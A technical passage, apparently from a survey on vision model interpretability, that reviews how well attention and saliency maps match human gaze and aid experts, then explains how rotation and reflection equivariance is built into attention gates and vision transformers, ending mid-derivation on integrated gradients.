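Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, tried to make attention maps both more faithful and more plausible. Their method starts like attention rollout but keeps the heads separate. For each head $h$ it then calculates the mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of the resulting values $\hat A_h$ and discards everything that is not well above the mean:

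$$M=\sum_h w_h\,\mathbf{1}\left[\hat A_h\geq\mu_h+K\sigma_h\right],\qquad w_h=\max \hat A_h$$

The bracket is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. If a head's values are 1, 1, 1 and 5, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation 1.73, so with $K=1$ only the 5 is kept. A second version does the same with gradient-weighted attention.

The filter relies on the assumption that rare, high values are informative. This is doubtful for vision transformers with high-norm tokens, because the filter could keep the bright spots from those tokens and remove weaker but useful weights.

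For the comparison with people, Ayyar and colleagues used 284 photographs of Mexican buildings from the MexCulture collection and 1,000 everyday scenes from SALICON. An eye tracker had recorded where volunteers looked while they identified each building's architectural style. For the SALICON scenes, people had pointed with a mouse instead.

One of their measures, similarity, scales the map $S$ and the gaze record $G$ so that each sums to one, and adds up the smaller value at each position:

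$$\mathrm{SIM}(S,G)=\sum_i\min(S_i,G_i)$$

Identical maps score 1, but a map with no information can also score well. If people's gaze is spread over four regions as 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, a uniform map scores 0.70. Small differences in similarity therefore mean little. Ayyar and colleagues also calculated the correlation between map and gaze, and an AUC. The AUC is the probability that the map is brighter at a point people looked at than at a point they did not, and 0.5 is chance.

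| Map | Correlation, MexCulture | AUC, MexCulture | Correlation, SALICON | AUC, SALICON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Filtered attention | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Filtered attention with gradients | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Filtering brought the maps somewhat closer to human gaze, and adding gradients brought them closer still. The scores varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 for the correlations on MexCulture. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as a bright spot in the centre of every picture, which might have scored quite well because people tend to look at the centre of a photograph.

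The results for AttnLRP, a recent form of relevance propagation, show how much faithfulness and plausibility can differ. In a perturbation test on MexCulture, it did almost as well as filtered attention with gradients (0.90 against 0.92), but its AUC for gaze was much lower. Ayyar and colleagues argue that plausibility should take precedence because people read the maps. This is reasonable for choosing between equally faithful maps but risky as a general rule, because it could favour the plausible but unfaithful maps that worried Jacovi and Goldberg.

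### Ratings and their limits

Specialists can also judge maps directly. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists looked at 912 scans with Grad-CAM heatmaps. They judged whether the bright areas were tumours and whether the map missed anything suspicious or highlighted anything irrelevant. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% without the heatmap to 99.9% with it. However, they always read the scans without the heatmap first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing each scan twice.

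Clinicians often rate explanations favourably. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, mostly heatmaps. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. But only two of the 51 used attention maps, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, often because they had few participants.

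People also do not seem to know which explanations help them. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which used text and tabular data, users' ratings of explanations did not predict how well the explanations helped them anticipate a model's behaviour.

### Maps as an aid to catching errors

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) tested attention maps from a transformer that answers questions about pictures in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*. Online workers saw a picture and a question and guessed whether the network would answer correctly, earning a bonus for accurate guesses. One group also saw the network's attention map, averaged over the heads of the last layer.

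The maps did not help workers, who guessed correctly 57.18% of the time without them and 56.87% with them. Ray and colleagues found a likely reason when they compared the maps with records of where people look to answer the same questions. Workers tended to trust the network when its map covered the relevant area, but the maps matched the human records about equally well whether the network was right or wrong (rank correlations of 0.32 and 0.31). In one example, the map correctly highlights a dump truck, but the network calls it a pickup.

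Ray and colleagues then added "error maps" from a second network trained to predict when the first would fail. With these and a better choice of attention head, workers' accuracy rose to 60.00%. They became better at spotting wrong answers (from 49.31% to 60.42%) but worse at recognising right ones (from 64.02% to 59.53%), so part of the change came from workers being more inclined to judge any answer wrong.

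Heatmaps can also make people less accurate. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 94 radiographers and radiography students to look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. Participants answered before seeing any feedback, again after seeing a heatmap, and again after seeing the network's diagnosis. On images with an abnormality, average accuracy fell from 65.85% to 57.62% after the heatmap and rose to 72.35% after the diagnosis. Across all images, the heatmap made almost no difference to accuracy.

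The researchers deliberately chose a network that performed poorly on these X-rays. It was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations, and many participants used their phones. The result shows that a heatmap can lead people to abandon a correct answer, but not that heatmaps from a good classifier do harm.

In trials with better networks, often the predicted label helps but the heatmap adds little. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the network's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. In another trial, with 92 radiologists reading mammograms, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, although the researchers had designed those heatmaps by hand.

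Results from skin cancer studies are more mixed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports no significant gain in accuracy when 116 clinicians saw explanations as well as predictions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, but 20 of them did worse with explanations. Explanations can improve average accuracy, but the benefit seems small and unreliable.

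### Shortcuts that only a person would recognise

The best reason to show people maps is that they can notice when a network relies on something it should not. Suppose a classifier has learned that X-rays from one hospital usually show pneumonia, and it recognises that hospital by a tag printed in the corner. A map that highlights the tag would do well in a perturbation test, because covering the tag changes the prediction. But only someone who knows that the tag has no medical meaning would see that the classifier is unsafe. The same is true of a bright strip along the border of the image. In either case, a low plausibility score would be useful, and the developer could confirm that the network relies on the tag or the border by covering it.

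Experiments provide good evidence that heatmaps can expose such shortcuts. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Online participants studied a few pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for new pictures without seeing any explanation. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so recognising the animals was not enough to predict them.

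By the last of three rounds, participants who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps along with pictures and the classifier's answers predicted those answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for participants who had seen only the pictures and answers. A control group shown heatmaps unrelated to the classifier scored 61.4%, so the benefit did not come just from having something extra to look at. Colin and colleagues tested six saliency methods but no attention maps. To be as useful as the Grad-CAM heatmaps, attention maps would need to highlight the background just as clearly.

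Readable maps can also let experts intervene. In *Interpretable and Reliable Oral Cancer Classifier with Attention Mechanism*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a network that multiplies its features by an attention map, much as an attention gate does. In two of three example photographs, an ordinary network's heatmap concentrated on teeth, while the new network's attention map lay more accurately on the lesion. Experts then corrected the attention maps by hand and reran the rest of the network. Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 90.3%, and the predicted probability of "suspicious" for one photograph of a lesion rose from 0.520 to 0.790.

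The change in output confirms that this network uses the map. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the corrections followed specialists' annotations of lesions and healthy tissue, which gave the network part of the answer.

### The wrong cue in the right region

A plausible map gives much weaker evidence than an implausible one. A classifier might detect a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The tube lies within the chest, so the map could fall inside a radiologist's outline and score well while the classifier missed untreated patients.

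Colin and colleagues found a similar limit with an ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. None of the six methods helped participants predict its answers. The highlighted regions looked much alike in the two species, and Colin and colleagues suggest that people needed to know *what* the classifier used there, not just where. A map may show that the ears matter without showing whether the classifier responds to their shape, colour or size, and a more faithful map of the same kind would not show this either.

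Developers should therefore be wary of choosing a network because its maps look right. In Chung and colleagues' bone X-ray experiment, the network pretrained with labels had the most hits in the pointing game (94%), but the MAE network, with 76%, classified images more accurately (82.2% against 80.6%). Someone choosing by the maps would have picked the less accurate classifier, with no evidence that it used better cues.

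Training a map to imitate human attention has the same weakness. When Ray and colleagues did this, the map's correlation with the human records rose to 0.57 when the network answered correctly, but it was still 0.54 when the network was wrong. The map had become more convincing in both cases, so its appearance gave people little help in telling correct answers from wrong ones.

Researchers can also choose illustrations for how the maps look. *Clinical Application of Vision Transformers for Melanoma Classification* illustrates a 24-layer network with maps from one selected image, including an average over layers 3 to 5. Such a figure shows what those layers did with that image, but not how often the maps look like this. Chung and colleagues found both accurate and inaccurate maps for every method they tested, depending on which images they picked.

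## How rotation and reflection symmetry is built into attention

A figure of one image in one orientation also doesn't show how the attention map would change if someone rotated the image. Some networks are built so that the map rotates or flips with the image, regardless of the training data. The architecture of an ordinary network doesn't guarantee this, and a nine-pixel image is enough to show why.

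### A filter with a direction

Take an image whose middle row is 1, 2, 0 and whose other pixels are 0:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&2&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This example uses a miniature attention gate with a filter, a ReLU and a normalisation. The filter scores each pixel as its own value minus the value of its left neighbour, counting everything outside the image as 0. This gives the middle row scores of 1, 1 and −2. The ReLU sets negative scores to 0 and the normalisation divides by the maximum, so the middle row of the map is 1, 1, 0.

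When the image is turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, its middle column is 0, 2, 1 from top to bottom. The left neighbours of these three pixels are all 0, so the scores are 0, 2, 1 and the map is 0, 1, 0.5. A map that turned with the image would have 0, 1, 1 there. The turn has reduced the weight of the pixel of brightness 1 from 1 to 0.5, although the content of the picture is the same.

The problem is that the filter always compares a pixel with the one on its left. Suppose the network instead computes the difference from each of the four neighbours and keeps the largest. The middle row of the map is now 0.5, 1, 0, and after the turn the middle column is 0, 1, 0.5, so the map has turned exactly with the image. The new map of the upright image also differs from the first one, so building in symmetry changes what a network computes even when the image isn't turned.

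The separate differences show how this works:

| Neighbour subtracted | Original image, middle row | Turned image, middle column from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1, −2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Lower | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 |
| Right | −1, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Upper | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 2, −1 |

An anticlockwise turn moves the left end of the row to the bottom of the column, which reverses each list. Each list also moves to a different channel, with the "left" scores going to "lower", "lower" to "right", "right" to "upper" and "upper" to "left". The four channels are therefore equivariant only as a set, and taking the maximum removes the dependence on their order.

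### Group convolution

The four differences are rotated copies of one filter. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling made this idea into a general layer, the group convolution. For an image $f$ and a filter $\psi$, the layer computes a response at every position $p$ and for every rotation or reflection $s$ in the group:

$$F(p,s)=\sum_q f(q)\,\psi\big(s^{-1}(q-p)\big)$$

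This is the response at $p$ of the filter transformed by $s$. Each filter produces four numbers per position for $C_4$ and eight for $D_4$, one for each orientation channel.

The proof of equivariance is a change of variable. If $r$ transforms the image, the new image has the value $f(r^{-1}q)$ at pixel $q$. Substituting $q=rq'$ gives

$$\sum_q f(r^{-1}q)\,\psi\big(s^{-1}(q-p)\big)=\sum_{q'} f(q')\,\psi\big((r^{-1}s)^{-1}(q'-r^{-1}p)\big)=F(r^{-1}p,\,r^{-1}s)$$

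The responses keep the same values but move to new positions and from one orientation channel to another, as in the table.

Later layers receive orientation channels as well as positions, so their filters need a weight for each orientation:

$$F'(p,s)=\sum_q\sum_t F(q,t)\,\Psi\big(s^{-1}(q-p),\,s^{-1}t\big)$$

The weight depends on $s^{-1}t$, the orientation of the input channel relative to the output channel. A filter can therefore respond to a horizontal edge next to a vertical one and give the same response when the whole pattern turns. The same substitution proves that this layer is equivariant. A ReLU preserves equivariance because it acts on each number separately, and adding a bias preserves it if all orientations of a feature share the same bias.

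The network eventually has to combine the orientation channels, because a classifier's label must be invariant and an attention map has one number per location. Cohen and Welling got lower error by combining them late. On randomly rotated handwritten digits, an ordinary seven-layer network had an error of 5.03%. A $C_4$ network had an error of 3.21% when it took the maximum over orientations after every layer, and 2.28% when it did so only after the last convolution. Combining the channels early discards information about how the parts of a digit are oriented relative to each other, which later layers could have used.

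Orientation channels make the features larger, so Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters for $C_4$ and divided it by about three for $D_4$ to keep the number of parameters roughly constant. Even so, the error of a 44-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fell from 9.45% to 6.46% with $D_4$. The objects in these photographs are mostly upright, so the benefit does not require data that look the same in every orientation. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) could not reproduce these exact figures but reports a larger drop, from 13.10% to 8.06%.

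### Steerable filters

Rotating a filter by 90 degrees moves its weights to other points on the pixel grid, but rotating it by 45 degrees would put weights between grid points. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* avoids this by defining each filter as a smooth function of the angle $\phi$ and the distance from the centre. The function is built from waves around a ring, such as $\cos(\mu\phi)$ multiplied by a bell-shaped profile that peaks at some radius. Training sets the weight of each building block, and the software then samples the resulting filter on the grid.

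The filter has to satisfy one condition for every transformation $r$ in the group:

$$k(rx)=\rho_{\text{out}}(r)\,k(x)\,\rho_{\text{in}}(r)^{-1}$$

Here $k(x)$ is the matrix of weights at offset $x$ from the filter's centre, and $\rho_{\text{in}}$ and $\rho_{\text{out}}$ describe how the channels at one location change when the image is transformed by $r$. If the input and output each have a single number per location with no orientation, both $\rho$'s equal 1 and the condition becomes $k(rx)=k(x)$, so the filter must look the same in every orientation. Under $D_4$, such a 3 by 3 filter has only three free weights, for the centre, the four sides and the four corners, and it cannot distinguish a horizontal edge from a vertical one. Group convolution uses orientation channels, which $\rho$ reorders. The condition then allows filters with a direction, provided that their rotated copies are also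 present.

In Weiler and Cesa's tests on rotated and reflected digits, adding orientations reduced the error until there were around 8 to 12 of them.

### Why the gate's map turns with the image

Bowles and colleagues used steerable filters to build an equivariant attention gate for their radio galaxy classifier. Like the gate in the ultrasound network, it combines local features $x$ with coarser features $g$:

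$$\alpha=\sigma\Big(W\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_x x+U\,W_g\,g\big)\Big)$$

$W_x$, $W_g$ and $W$ are 1 by 1 convolutions, $U$ enlarges the coarse grid by bilinear interpolation, and $\sigma$ is range normalisation. Suppose the layers before the gate are equivariant. When $r$ transforms the image, the features at location $p$ become $\rho(r)\,x(r^{-1}p)$. These features come from the location that $r$ moved to $p$, and $\rho(r)$ reorders their orientation channels. The coarse features transform in the same way. The attention map is equivariant if every step of the gate preserves this pattern.

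A 1 by 1 convolution multiplies the features at each location by the same matrix, without using any neighbours. Moving the locations around therefore makes no difference, but reordering the channels can. If $W_x$ used only the channel that subtracts the left neighbour, the gate would have the fault of the first example. The matrix must give the same result whether the reordering comes before or after it:

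$$W_x\,\rho(r)=\rho'(r)\,W_x$$

where $\rho'(r)$ reorders the channels that come out. For one feature with four rotations, this forces the matrix to be circulant, meaning that each row repeats the row above it, shifted by one place:

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b&c&d\\d&a&b&c\\c&d&a&b\\b&c&d&a\end{pmatrix}$$

It has four free weights instead of 16. The last convolution, $W$, produces a single score per location. This score must not depend on the order of the channels, so $W$ gives equal weight to all orientations of a feature. Taking the maximum over the orientations first would also work.

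Bilinear interpolation treats rows and columns alike, so enlarging the coarse grid and then turning it gives the same result as turning it first, as long as the coarse and fine grids share a centre. Both terms inside the ReLU are therefore rearranged in the same way, and so is their sum. The ReLU acts on each number separately, so reordering the numbers before or after it gives the same result. The transformed image therefore has the same scores as the original, rearranged as $q(r^{-1}p)$.

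Range normalisation is the one step that uses the whole grid. It needs the lowest score $m$ and the highest score $M$, and moving scores around changes neither of them. The new map is

$$\frac{q(r^{-1}p)-m}{M-m}=\alpha(r^{-1}p)$$

which is the old map after the transformation $r$. Softmax works for the same reason, since the sum over all locations stays the same, and a sigmoid needs nothing from the other locations.

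The gate then multiplies all orientation channels at a location by the same weight, so its output transforms in the same way as its input and more equivariant layers can follow it. The proof doesn't depend on the values of the learned parameters, so it holds even for an untrained gate. It guarantees how the map changes when the image is rotated or reflected, but not that the bright regions mattered to the label.

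### What breaks the symmetry in a transformer

Self-attention has no built-in notion of where a token is. If a matrix $P$ puts the tokens in a different order, the output is the same set of vectors in that new order:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{PQ\,(PK)^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)PV=P\;\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)V$$

A quarter turn of an image reorders its patches, so this property is useful, but two steps before the first attention layer interfere with it. The patch embedding uses one fixed matrix to convert a patch's pixels into a vector. The turn also rotates the pixels inside each patch, so the vector changes. The position encoding then adds a vector that depends on the patch's place in the grid, not its content. An equivariant transformer has to correct both steps, and its later layers have to handle orientation channels correctly.

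The first repairs came from convolutional networks with attention added. Romero and Hoogendoorn (2019), in *Co-Attentive Equivariant Neural Networks*, observed that some combinations of orientations hardly ever occur, such as an upright face with a sideways nose. Their networks therefore weight the orientation channels at each location. From the responses $x$ of one feature in $n$ orientations, the layer computes

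$$\tilde a=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{x\tilde A}{n}\right),\qquad \hat x=\frac{\tilde a}{\max(\tilde a)}\odot x$$

The learned matrix $\tilde A$ is circulant, so if the responses shift by one orientation, the weights shift with them. These weights apply to orientations rather than places, so they do not form a usual attention map.

Romero and Hoogendoorn report that their networks beat the corresponding group convolutions on rotated digits and on CIFAR-10. However, *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* reports higher CIFAR-10 errors for two attentive $D_4$ networks (9.12% and 10.82%) than for the plain one (8.06%). Differences in training could explain either result.

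*REViT* (Zaheer, Holston and Park, 2026) describes two later methods. In 2020 Romero and three co-authors published another group convolution with attention. With $D_4$, it reached 89.12% accuracy on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images that may contain tumours, compared with 88.36% for the plain $D_4$ network. In 2021 Romero and Cordonnier moved to pure self-attention and replaced the absolute position vectors with relative ones, which depend on the horizontal and vertical offset between two tokens and on the difference between their orientations.

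Relative encodings take a lot of computation and memory because every attention layer must recompute them. On small images, Zaheer and colleagues measured 232 million multiplications and additions and 162 megabytes of memory for the 2021 design with $C_4$, compared with 116 million and 36 megabytes for their own network of about the same size.

### Octic transformers

Nordström and colleagues built $D_4$, the eight symmetries of a square, into large vision transformers and reduced the computation they need. The reduction comes from how the models store the orientation channels. With a flip alone, two responses $a$ and $b$ swap places when the image flips, so $a+b$ stays the same and $a-b$ changes sign. A linear layer that preserves this symmetry can turn sums into sums and differences into differences, but it cannot mix the two, so it needs two weights instead of four. $D_4$ gives five types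 of component instead of two, and a layer needs an eighth of the parameters and 5.33 times fewer operations.

The patch embedding uses filters constrained to produce these components. The position vectors are still learned, but when a rotation or flip moves one grid position to another, applying the same rotation or flip to the first position's vector must give the second's. The class token starts with nonzero values only in components that rotations and flips leave unchanged.

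Attention itself needs no special treatment. If a transformation changes a query to $\rho q$ and a key to $\rho k$, and $\rho$ preserves lengths and angles, then

$$(\rho q)^{\top}(\rho k)=q^{\top}k$$

The score of each pair of tokens stays the same. Since the class token has no position in the grid, its weights on the patches move with the patches, which makes its attention map equivariant.

Nordström and colleagues trained two versions, both with octic layers in the first half of the network and ordinary layers in the second. One version converts the features to invariant components at the halfway point. Its tokens still move with the image, so its last-layer map should rotate when the image does. The other version, a hybrid, stops enforcing the symmetry at the halfway point, so its last-layer map is not guaranteed to rotate with the image.

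For the "huge" model on ImageNet, the invariant version reached 84.7% accuracy and the hybrid 85.0%, compared with 84.6% for an ordinary transformer. The invariant version used 38% fewer operations than the ordinary transformer but processed only 15% more images per second, because current hardware runs its small matrices less efficiently. On randomly rotated images, accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points for the ordinary model and 13.4 for the hybrid, but did not fall for the invariant version. The hybrid's slight lead on upright photographs probably comes from using their orientation.

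### Three designs from 2026

*Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* stays closer to the original architecture. Its patch embedding is a group convolution that moves across the image in steps of one patch, and the layers that produce its queries, keys and values share weights in the same way as the gate above. Positions that the group maps onto each other receive the same position vector. In a 14 by 14 grid with $C_4$, this leaves 49 vectors instead of 196. The paper also converts the Swin Transformer, which computes attention inside local windows and reduces the grid in stages.

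Zaheer and colleagues leave out position encodings. Their network computes queries, keys and values with group convolutions, which already depend on how neighbouring features are arranged. Each token attends to every position in every orientation, so a weight $A(x,s;y,t)$ links position $x$ in orientation $s$ to position $y$ in orientation $t$. When $r$ transforms the image, the weight becomes $A(r^{-1}x,r^{-1}s;\,r^{-1}y,r^{-1}t)$. Drawing an ordinary attention map from these weights would require summing over the orientations, which keeps the map equivariant.

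Each extra orientation adds computation. On rotated digits, the number of operations rose from 29 million without rotations to 116 million with $C_4$ and 233 million with $C_8$. In a separate comparison, accuracy rose from 98.73% with four rotations to 98.92% with eight and 99.01% with twelve, then fell to 98.89% with sixteen.

Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, give a construction for any finite group of rotations and reflections. For $D_6$ they use hexagonal patches on a hexagonal grid, which a 60-degree turn maps onto itself. They prove that enlarging the group can only shrink the set of functions a network of fixed design can compute. They also prove that, with one attention head, their layer can compute every equivariant function that an ordinary self-attention layer can.

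Their experiments used aerial photographs and very small models, with at most half a million parameters. When they trained on 10% of the data, the equivariant models were clearly more accurate than the ordinary one. With all the data, accuracy was practically the same, though the $D_2$ model seemed slightly worse. Built-in symmetry seems to help most when training data is scarce.

The other designs have results on ImageNet:

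| Equivariant network | Symmetry | Accuracy | Ordinary transformer | Parameters, equivariant and ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordström and colleagues, huge, invariant | $D_4$ | 84.7% | 84.6% | 362 and 632 million |
| *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, tiny | Rotations | 74.41% | 74.28% | 8 and 6 million |
| *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, base | Reflections | 80.28% | 77.18% | 38 and 87 million |
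| Zaheer and colleagues | $D_4$ | 79.27% | 72.08% | 18 and 22 million |

Weak baselines may account for much of the two large gains. The ordinary base model reached 77.18%, which is lower than the 78.23% that an ordinary small model in the same paper reached with a quarter of the parameters. The ordinary model that Zaheer and colleagues trained is also small, but it scored six points lower than the other small model. The table still supports the more modest conclusion that a transformer can have these symmetries without losing accuracy on upright photographs.

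### How exact the symmetry is

Zaheer and colleagues also measured how well the symmetry holds in practice. They transformed 1,024 test images, computed the features just before the classifier, and compared them with the transformed features of the original images. The equivariance error is the mean absolute difference between the two.

| Images and group | Ordinary transformer | Equivariant transformer |
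|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, $C_4$ | 0.31 | 0.000015 |
| Rotated digits, $C_8$ | 0.44 | 0.019 |
| Tissue, $C_4$ | 0.55 | 0.000044 |
| Tissue, $C_8$ | 0.57 | 0.040 |
| Tissue, $C_4$, first layer halves the grid | not tested | 0.043 |

The error depends on how large a network's features are, so comparisons between the columns are rough. The ordinary transformer also had no training on rotated copies. In the last column, the error for quarter turns is so small that it is probably just rounding error. It rises by a factor of about a thousand when the group includes 45-degree turns, and by about as much when the first layer reduces the grid. Group convolutions without attention had similar errors for $C_4$ and $C_8$, so attention does not seem to be the cause.

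#### Turns of 45 degrees

A 45-degree turn requires interpolation between pixels. Suppose an image is black except for one pixel of brightness 1, immediately to the right of the centre. After a 45-degree turn with bilinear interpolation, the pixel diagonally next to the centre has a brightness of 0.59, and two pixels beside it have 0.21 each. The turned image is blurred, so even a perfectly equivariant network would receive different information from it than from the original.

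The filters are also imprecise. A small filter has too few pixels around each ring to represent a wave with many peaks, so the wave looks like one with fewer peaks. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* discards the waves with the most peaks, which reduces the error but also limits the detail a filter can have. Bowles and colleagues used 5 by 5 filters, and they suspect that this small size causes a faint residual pattern in their equivariant maps, whose symmetry matches the order of the group. If so, a viewer could mistake an artifact of the architecture for structure in the galaxy.

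#### Image corners

Turning a square image by 45 degrees pushes its corners, about 17% of its area, outside the frame and leaves empty triangles in the frame's corners. A network can respond to the edges of those triangles, even though they have nothing to do with the subject of the picture.

Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, removed this cue by setting to zero every pixel outside the largest circle that fits in the image, in both training and testing. The circle keeps 79% of the area. Losing the rest is reasonable when the object is in the middle of the frame, but not when something important is near a corner.

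#### Pooling and steps larger than one pixel

Networks often shrink their grids by pooling, for example by keeping the largest value in each block of two by two pixels. If the grid is 75 by 75 pixels, this gives 37 blocks in each direction and leaves out the last row and column. If the image is then rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise before pooling, the right edge, which was left out before, moves to the top and is included, while the left edge moves to the bottom and is left out.

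The damage goes beyond the edges, because the remaining pixels also form different blocks. In a row of five pixels with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, max pooling in blocks of two gives 2 and 4. Pooling the reversed row gives 5 and 3, which becomes 3 and 5 when reversed back, so neither value matches the original result.

Edixhoven and colleagues prove that a layer is exactly equivariant to quarter turns only if

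$$(i-k)\bmod s=0$$

where $i$ is the width of the input, $k$ the width of the block or filter, and $s$ the step from one to the next. With $i=75$, $k=2$ and $s=2$ the remainder is 1. A grid of 76 pixels would satisfy the rule, and so would blocks three pixels wide on the grid of 75. The rule may also explain the last row of the table of errors. The tissue images are 96 pixels wide, and a filter with an odd width that moves two pixels at a time breaks the rule on any even width.

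Changing the input size by one pixel can determine whether a network is invariant to rotation. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a small $C_4$ network, whose output was supposed to be invariant, to distinguish an image from a copy rotated by a quarter turn. It did so perfectly when the input size was 32 pixels but could not do it at all at 33.

Networks can also learn to exploit this weakness without being explicitly trained to do so. During training on ImageNet with ordinary class labels, the equivariance error in the last stage of a $C_4$ network rose above its initial value. The error in the last layer also grew on PatchCamelyon, where orientation should carry no information. Measuring the error in an untrained network may therefore underestimate the error after training. Zaheer and colleagues tested their ImageNet model with random parameters and found errors of up to about 0.002.

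Choosing a suitable image size is the simplest remedy, but there are others. *Rotationally Equivariant Super-Resolution of Velocity Fields in Two-Dimensional Fluids* (2022) points out that keeping the central pixel of each 3 by 3 block works under quarter turns, while a 2 by 2 block has no central pixel. In *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (2021), the content of the features determines where the sampling grid starts, so the grid moves with the content. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* rotates each orientation channel to a standard orientation, shrinks it, and rotates it back. Each channel then loses a different edge, and the lost edges rotate with the image.

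These measurements concern features and predictions. The error in an attention map can be larger because range normalisation depends on the highest and lowest scores in the grid, so one stray value affects every weight. If the scores run from 0 to 2 and an artefact in one corner of the rotated image scores 4, all the other weights fall by half. Developers can check for this by rotating an image, computing its map, rotating the map back and subtracting it from the original image's map.

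## What consistency under rotation shows about an explanation

Whether a mismatch between the two maps counts against the explanation depends on how the classifier itself responds to the rotation. Crabbé and van der Schaar analyzed the case where the classifier's output never changes when the image is rotated.

### From an invariant classifier to a map that turns

Suppose a classifier is exactly invariant to half turns. It gives a photograph of a robin a probability of 0.9 for "robin", and covering the head lowers this to 0.4. Turning the photograph upside down leaves the probability at 0.9. Covering the head in the turned photograph again lowers it to 0.4, because the result is a turned copy of the first covered photograph. The output therefore depends on the head equally in both orientations. A map of the regions the output depends on must turn with the image so that it highlights the head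 both times.

This argument holds only if the network is invariant for every image, including partly covered ones. Giving the same answer for a single pair is not enough, because an ordinary network can reach that answer in different ways. *COSE* (2023) proposes a measure that applies the idea to individual pairs. Under this measure, a saliency map should follow the image when the output stays the same and change when the output changes. Both expectations can be wrong for an ordinary network. The second is wrong if, for example, the network bases both "robin" and a later wrong answer, "thrush", on the head. *DAVE* (2026) similarly keeps the part of a vision transformer's saliency map that moves consistently under small spatial changes. This may remove artefacts, but if the transformer isn't invariant, it may also remove real differences in what the network used.

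### The equivariance score

Crabbé and van der Schaar measure how closely an explanation $e$ follows the image with

$$\mathrm{Equiv}_G(e,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}s\big(e(g\cdot x),\,g\cdot e(x)\big),\qquad s(a,b)=\frac{a^{\top}b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where $|G|$ is the number of transformations in the group and $s$ is cosine similarity. For each transformation, the score compares the map of the transformed image with the transformed map of the original. A score of 1 means that the two always match, apart from their overall scale.

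Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. If a network returned the earlier example map, with rows (0.6, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1), after every quarter turn of the image, the similarities for 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees would be 1, 0.5, 0.38 and 0.5. The map should turn but never does, yet it would score 0.60. Part of this score comes from the 0-degree rotation, which always contributes a 1 unless the method is random. The rest arises because the weights are never negative, so the similarity between two maps cannot be negative either. On a large grid, two unrelated maps with weights spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. An equivariance score for an attention map therefore needs a baseline, such as the similarity between maps of different images. Saliency maps with positive and negative values have less of this problem, because unrelated ones tend to have similarities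 near zero.

### The proof for gradients

For gradients the result follows from the chain rule. Write the image as a list of pixel values $x$ and the transformation as a matrix $P$. For quarter turns and flips, $P$ is a permutation matrix, which moves each value to a new position without altering it. Invariance means that $f(Px)=f(x)$ for every $x$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives

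$$P^{\top}\,\nabla f(Px)=\nabla f(x)$$

The inverse of a permutation matrix is its transpose, so multiplying by $P$ gives

$$\nabla f(Px)=P\,\nabla f(x)$$

If a classifier's score stays the same when the image is rotated, then rotating the image rotates the gradient of that score in the same way. For example, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ stays the same when the two pixels swap places. Its gradient is (1, 3) at the image (3, 1). Swapping the pixels gives the image (1, 3), where the gradient is (3, 1).

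Integrated gradients, the saliency method mentioned earlier, needs one more condition. It moves in a straight line from a baseline image $\bar x$, often plain black, to the actual image, and averages the gradients along the way:

$$e(x)=(x-\bar x)\odot\int_0^1\nabla f\big(\bar x+t(x-\bar x)\big)\,dt$$

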